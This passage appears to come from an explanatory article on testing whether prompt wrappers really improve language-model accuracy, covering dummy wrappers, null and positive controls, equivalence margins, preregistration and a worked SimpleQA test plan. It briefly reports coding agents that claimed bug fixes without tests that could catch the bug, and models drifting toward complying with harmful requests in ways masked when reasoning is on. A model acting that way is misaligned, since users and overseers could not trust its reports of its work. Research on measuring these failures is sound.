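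Chen and colleagues tested the explanation by keeping the model's existing reasoning and restricting its next tokens so that it had to give a readable answer. Across 14 model-task combinations, this typically removed 71% of the difference between revision's total effect and its effect on questions where both replies were readable. The remainder could reflect real changes in the answers. The method also asks the model for a new answer rather than simply uncovering an existing one.

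Answers lost this way matter less on short factual questions than on long calculations, but a thinking model can still hit a token limit before it answers. Developers can raise the limit until almost no replies are cut off, and they can report unreadable replies separately from wrong ones.

### Constant answers and dummy wrappers

For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, a useful control is giving the same answer to every question, which shows whether a wrapper did more than push the model towards the most common option. For open questions about names and dates, any constant answer scores close to zero, so beating it doesn't show that the wrapper helped. A better control for these questions is the simplest setting that might produce the same gain, such as normal thinking with a one-sentence instruction about the answer format.

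A wrapper also makes the prompt longer and more structured, and it may change how the model formats its answer. A dummy wrapper, or placebo, keeps those features but leaves out the content that is supposed to help. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a test in which French–English vocabulary notes, placed before English questions, seemed to raise scores on three language tasks by five to nine points. Much of that gain arose because the prompts with notes used a different answer template from the prompts without them. When all prompts used the same template, the relevant notes added 2.33 points and random, unrelated notes added 2.60.

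*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) used two such controls for a prompt that tells a coding model to look for ways its program could fail. The prompt follows the philosopher Karl Popper's account of how science tests theories. The table shows how often a very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, solved a programming problem in at least one of eight attempts.

| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
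| Task only | 34.8% |
| Full prompt | 56.7% |
| Section headings of the full prompt, without the procedure | 56.7% |
| General coding advice of equal length | 54.3% |

The full prompt added 22 points, but the headings alone added as much. The 2.4-point difference between the full prompt and the general advice was not significant, although a test with 164 problems could easily miss a difference that small. The scores are also based on eight attempts at each coding problem rather than one answer to a factual question.

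If a dummy raises the score as much as the wrapper does, users still benefit, but the developer can get the same gain from simpler text. A fair dummy must leave the question and answer format intact. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) had to replace its first dummy, which had accidentally destroyed the task. The dummy should also match the wrapper in the amount of text the model writes and the number of calls. The experiments with "Let me think." showed that meaningless text before the answer can produce most of the gain from reasoning. Wrappers that make extra calls need a comparison with the same budget.

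A dummy can also have its own effect. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, studied coding agents that tested their own bug fixes. The researchers told the agents when a test would have passed even with the bug still present. A control group received only a general reminder to consider the quality of its evidence. The specific feedback reduced the share of runs that ended without any test of the actual bug, but the reminder alone accounted for about a third of the improvement.

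### Comparing the baseline with itself and with a known effect

A null test checks whether the evaluation itself works. The developer runs the baseline twice and analyses the second run as though it came from a wrapper. The difference in scores should be close to zero. A larger gap could mean that the provider changed the model between runs or that the grader could tell which run an answer came from.

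The test at Trane Technologies accidentally included something close to a null test. One method only repeated the baseline prompt, yet the grader strongly preferred its answers. A planned null test could have revealed that bias before the team compared any real methods. It would not have revealed the leaked reference answers in Xu and Chen's project, because a fault that affects both runs equally does not change the difference between their scores.

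A positive control uses a change with a known effect. If the test can't detect that effect, its failure to detect a gain from the wrapper is weak evidence that there was none. İşcan's prompts, for instance, could hardly have improved Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the model already solved 95.1% of the problems without them. For factual recall, a developer can turn thinking off and check that accuracy falls. A developer can also replace a known number of wrong answers with correct ones and check that the grader and the analysis measure the right gain.

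Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used both controls when measuring changes in models' behavior, such as whether they comply with harmful requests. In the negative control, two samples from the same model showed no difference, as they should. For the positive control, Kaplan trained models on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful.

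With reasoning off, the behavior of Qwen3.5-9B in the positive control got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning on, it looked normal until the share reached 90%. A test can therefore detect an effect in one reasoning mode and miss it in the other, although this experiment did not measure factual accuracy. A developer should run the controls in the mode that users will have.

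### A second model and a margin for equivalence

A result from one model may not apply to another. When Xu and Wu repeated their experiment on a second model, the general reminder helped again, but the specific feedback added no detectable gain. In Xu and Chen's studies, prompt search on the same ageing questions gained 34 points on Qwen3-14B but produced no detectable gain on the tuned 1.7B model. Testing one model is enough for someone who plans to use only that model, but a general claim about a wrapper needs at least one more, preferably from a different developer.

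A non-significant difference does not show that two conditions are equally good, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. To show equivalence, the developer chooses a margin in advance, such as two points, and checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2. To show only that a simpler method is not meaningfully worse, the developer can use a non-inferiority test, which requires the lower end of the interval to be above −2.

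Xu and Chen used an equivalence margin of five points in their preregistered studies. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.8 points lower with thinking off than with one searched prompt, with an interval from −5.1 to 3.5. The lower end was 0.1 points outside the margin, so they called the result inconclusive. A five-point margin would be too wide for testing most wrappers on factual questions, because a wrapper that adds two points would count as equivalent to one that adds nothing.

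A statistically significant gain can also be too small to matter. Xu and Wu set ten points in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Their specific feedback beat the reminder by 7.8 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 12.9. Because the interval excludes zero but includes ten, they could not say whether the effect was large enough to be useful.

### What preregistration adds

Preregistration prevents a developer from choosing the margin, the main measure or the baseline after seeing which choice makes the wrapper look best. The plan needs a date that other people can check. Xu and Chen stored the dates of their first three plans only in a private repository, but registered the fourth with the Open Science Framework, a public service.

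In the fourth study, the researchers did not log one promised record before the main test began. They disclosed this at the time but did not count it as a departure from the plan. After they had seen the results, an independent review pointed out that it was a departure under their own rules, and that after any departure they could only describe the results, not use them to confirm a claim. They applied the rule to the whole study and withdrew verdicts that had favored five of 12 claims, even though every measured value stayed the same.

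Developers who preregister an evaluation still need to inspect the prompts and run the controls, because the planned pipeline may be faulty. If it sends the reference answers to the model by mistake, following the plan exactly will give the wrong result.

### A test plan for a two-point gain

Suppose a wrapper has the model list related facts before answering, and its developer expects this to raise accuracy on short factual questions by two points. The baseline is the same model with its normal thinking setting and the same answer format. The dummy wrapper has the model restate the question at the same length as the list of facts.

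SimpleQA suits this test because it has 4,326 questions and mostly requires plain recall. Removing the 119 questions about Colombian founding dates leaves 4,207. The developer uses 207 of these to finish the wrapper and try out the pipeline, then keeps the other 4,000 for the test. During the trial, the developer checks that input token counts match the intended prompts and that fewer than 1% of replies are unreadable. Baseline accuracy should be between 20% and 85%, the range Chen and colleagues aimed for, so that the score can rise or fall.

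**Number of questions and repeats.** Suppose two baseline runs disagree on 12% of the 4,000 trial questions, and the wrapper and baseline disagree on 20%. With one answer per question, the standard error of the gain would be √(0.20/4,000), or 0.71 points. About 0.12 of the 0.20 comes from random variation in the answers. Averaging two answers per question in each condition halves that part and reduces the standard error to √(0.14/4,000), or 0.59 points. The test would then detect a true two-point gain about 92% of the time. Three conditions with two answers per question require 24,000 answers.

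The main result is the difference in accuracy between the wrapper and the baseline when every prompt tells the model to answer all questions. Requiring an answer ensures that a change in how often the model declines doesn't look like better recall. The developer counts unreadable replies as wrong and also reports them separately. A smaller test with the normal instructions can measure how much the wrapper changes the rate of declining.

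**Blinded grading.** A program extracts the final answer from every reply in the same way, removes anything that identifies the condition, and shuffles the answers. The grader sees only the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer. The two baseline runs are the null test, and a gap of more than about 1.1 points between them would need investigating. For the positive control, the developer copies the baseline answers, replaces the wrong answers to 80 questions with correct ones in different wording, and checks that the measured score rises by about two points.

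**Human-checked sample.** Two people check 400 randomly chosen questions on which the wrapper and baseline scores differ and 400 on which the scores match. They look up the facts themselves and don't know which condition produced each answer. If the grader errs on 1–2% of replies, this sample gives an estimate of how much those errors change the gain, with a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. If correcting for the errors changes the gain by more than one point, the result is undecided until the developer has a better grader.

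**Stopping rule.** The developer registers the plan, runs all 4,000 questions with the conditions mixed together, and looks at the scores only at the end. Checking five times along the way and stopping at the first significant result would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. If the result is inconclusive, a follow-up needs new questions.

The decision depends on the 95% confidence intervals. They extend about 1.2 points on each side of the measured gain.

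| Result | Example of the gain over the baseline | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The intervals against both the baseline and the dummy are above zero | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | For the wrapper |
| Only the interval against the baseline is above zero | 1.6 (0.4 to 2.8) | Accuracy rose, but perhaps not because of the listed facts |
| The interval against the baseline includes zero and ends below two | 0.3 (−0.9 to 1.5) | Against a two-point gain |
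| The interval against the baseline includes both zero and two | 1.0 (−0.2 to 2.2) | Undecided |

This plan works only if the developer cares about a gain of around two points. If the true gain is one point, the comparison with the baseline will be positive about 40% of the time, negative about 40% and undecided the rest. Detecting a one-point gain 80% of the time would take about 11,000 questions with the same number of repeats. Showing that the wrapper and the baseline are equivalent to within one point would take about 15,000, more than three times the number in SimpleQA.
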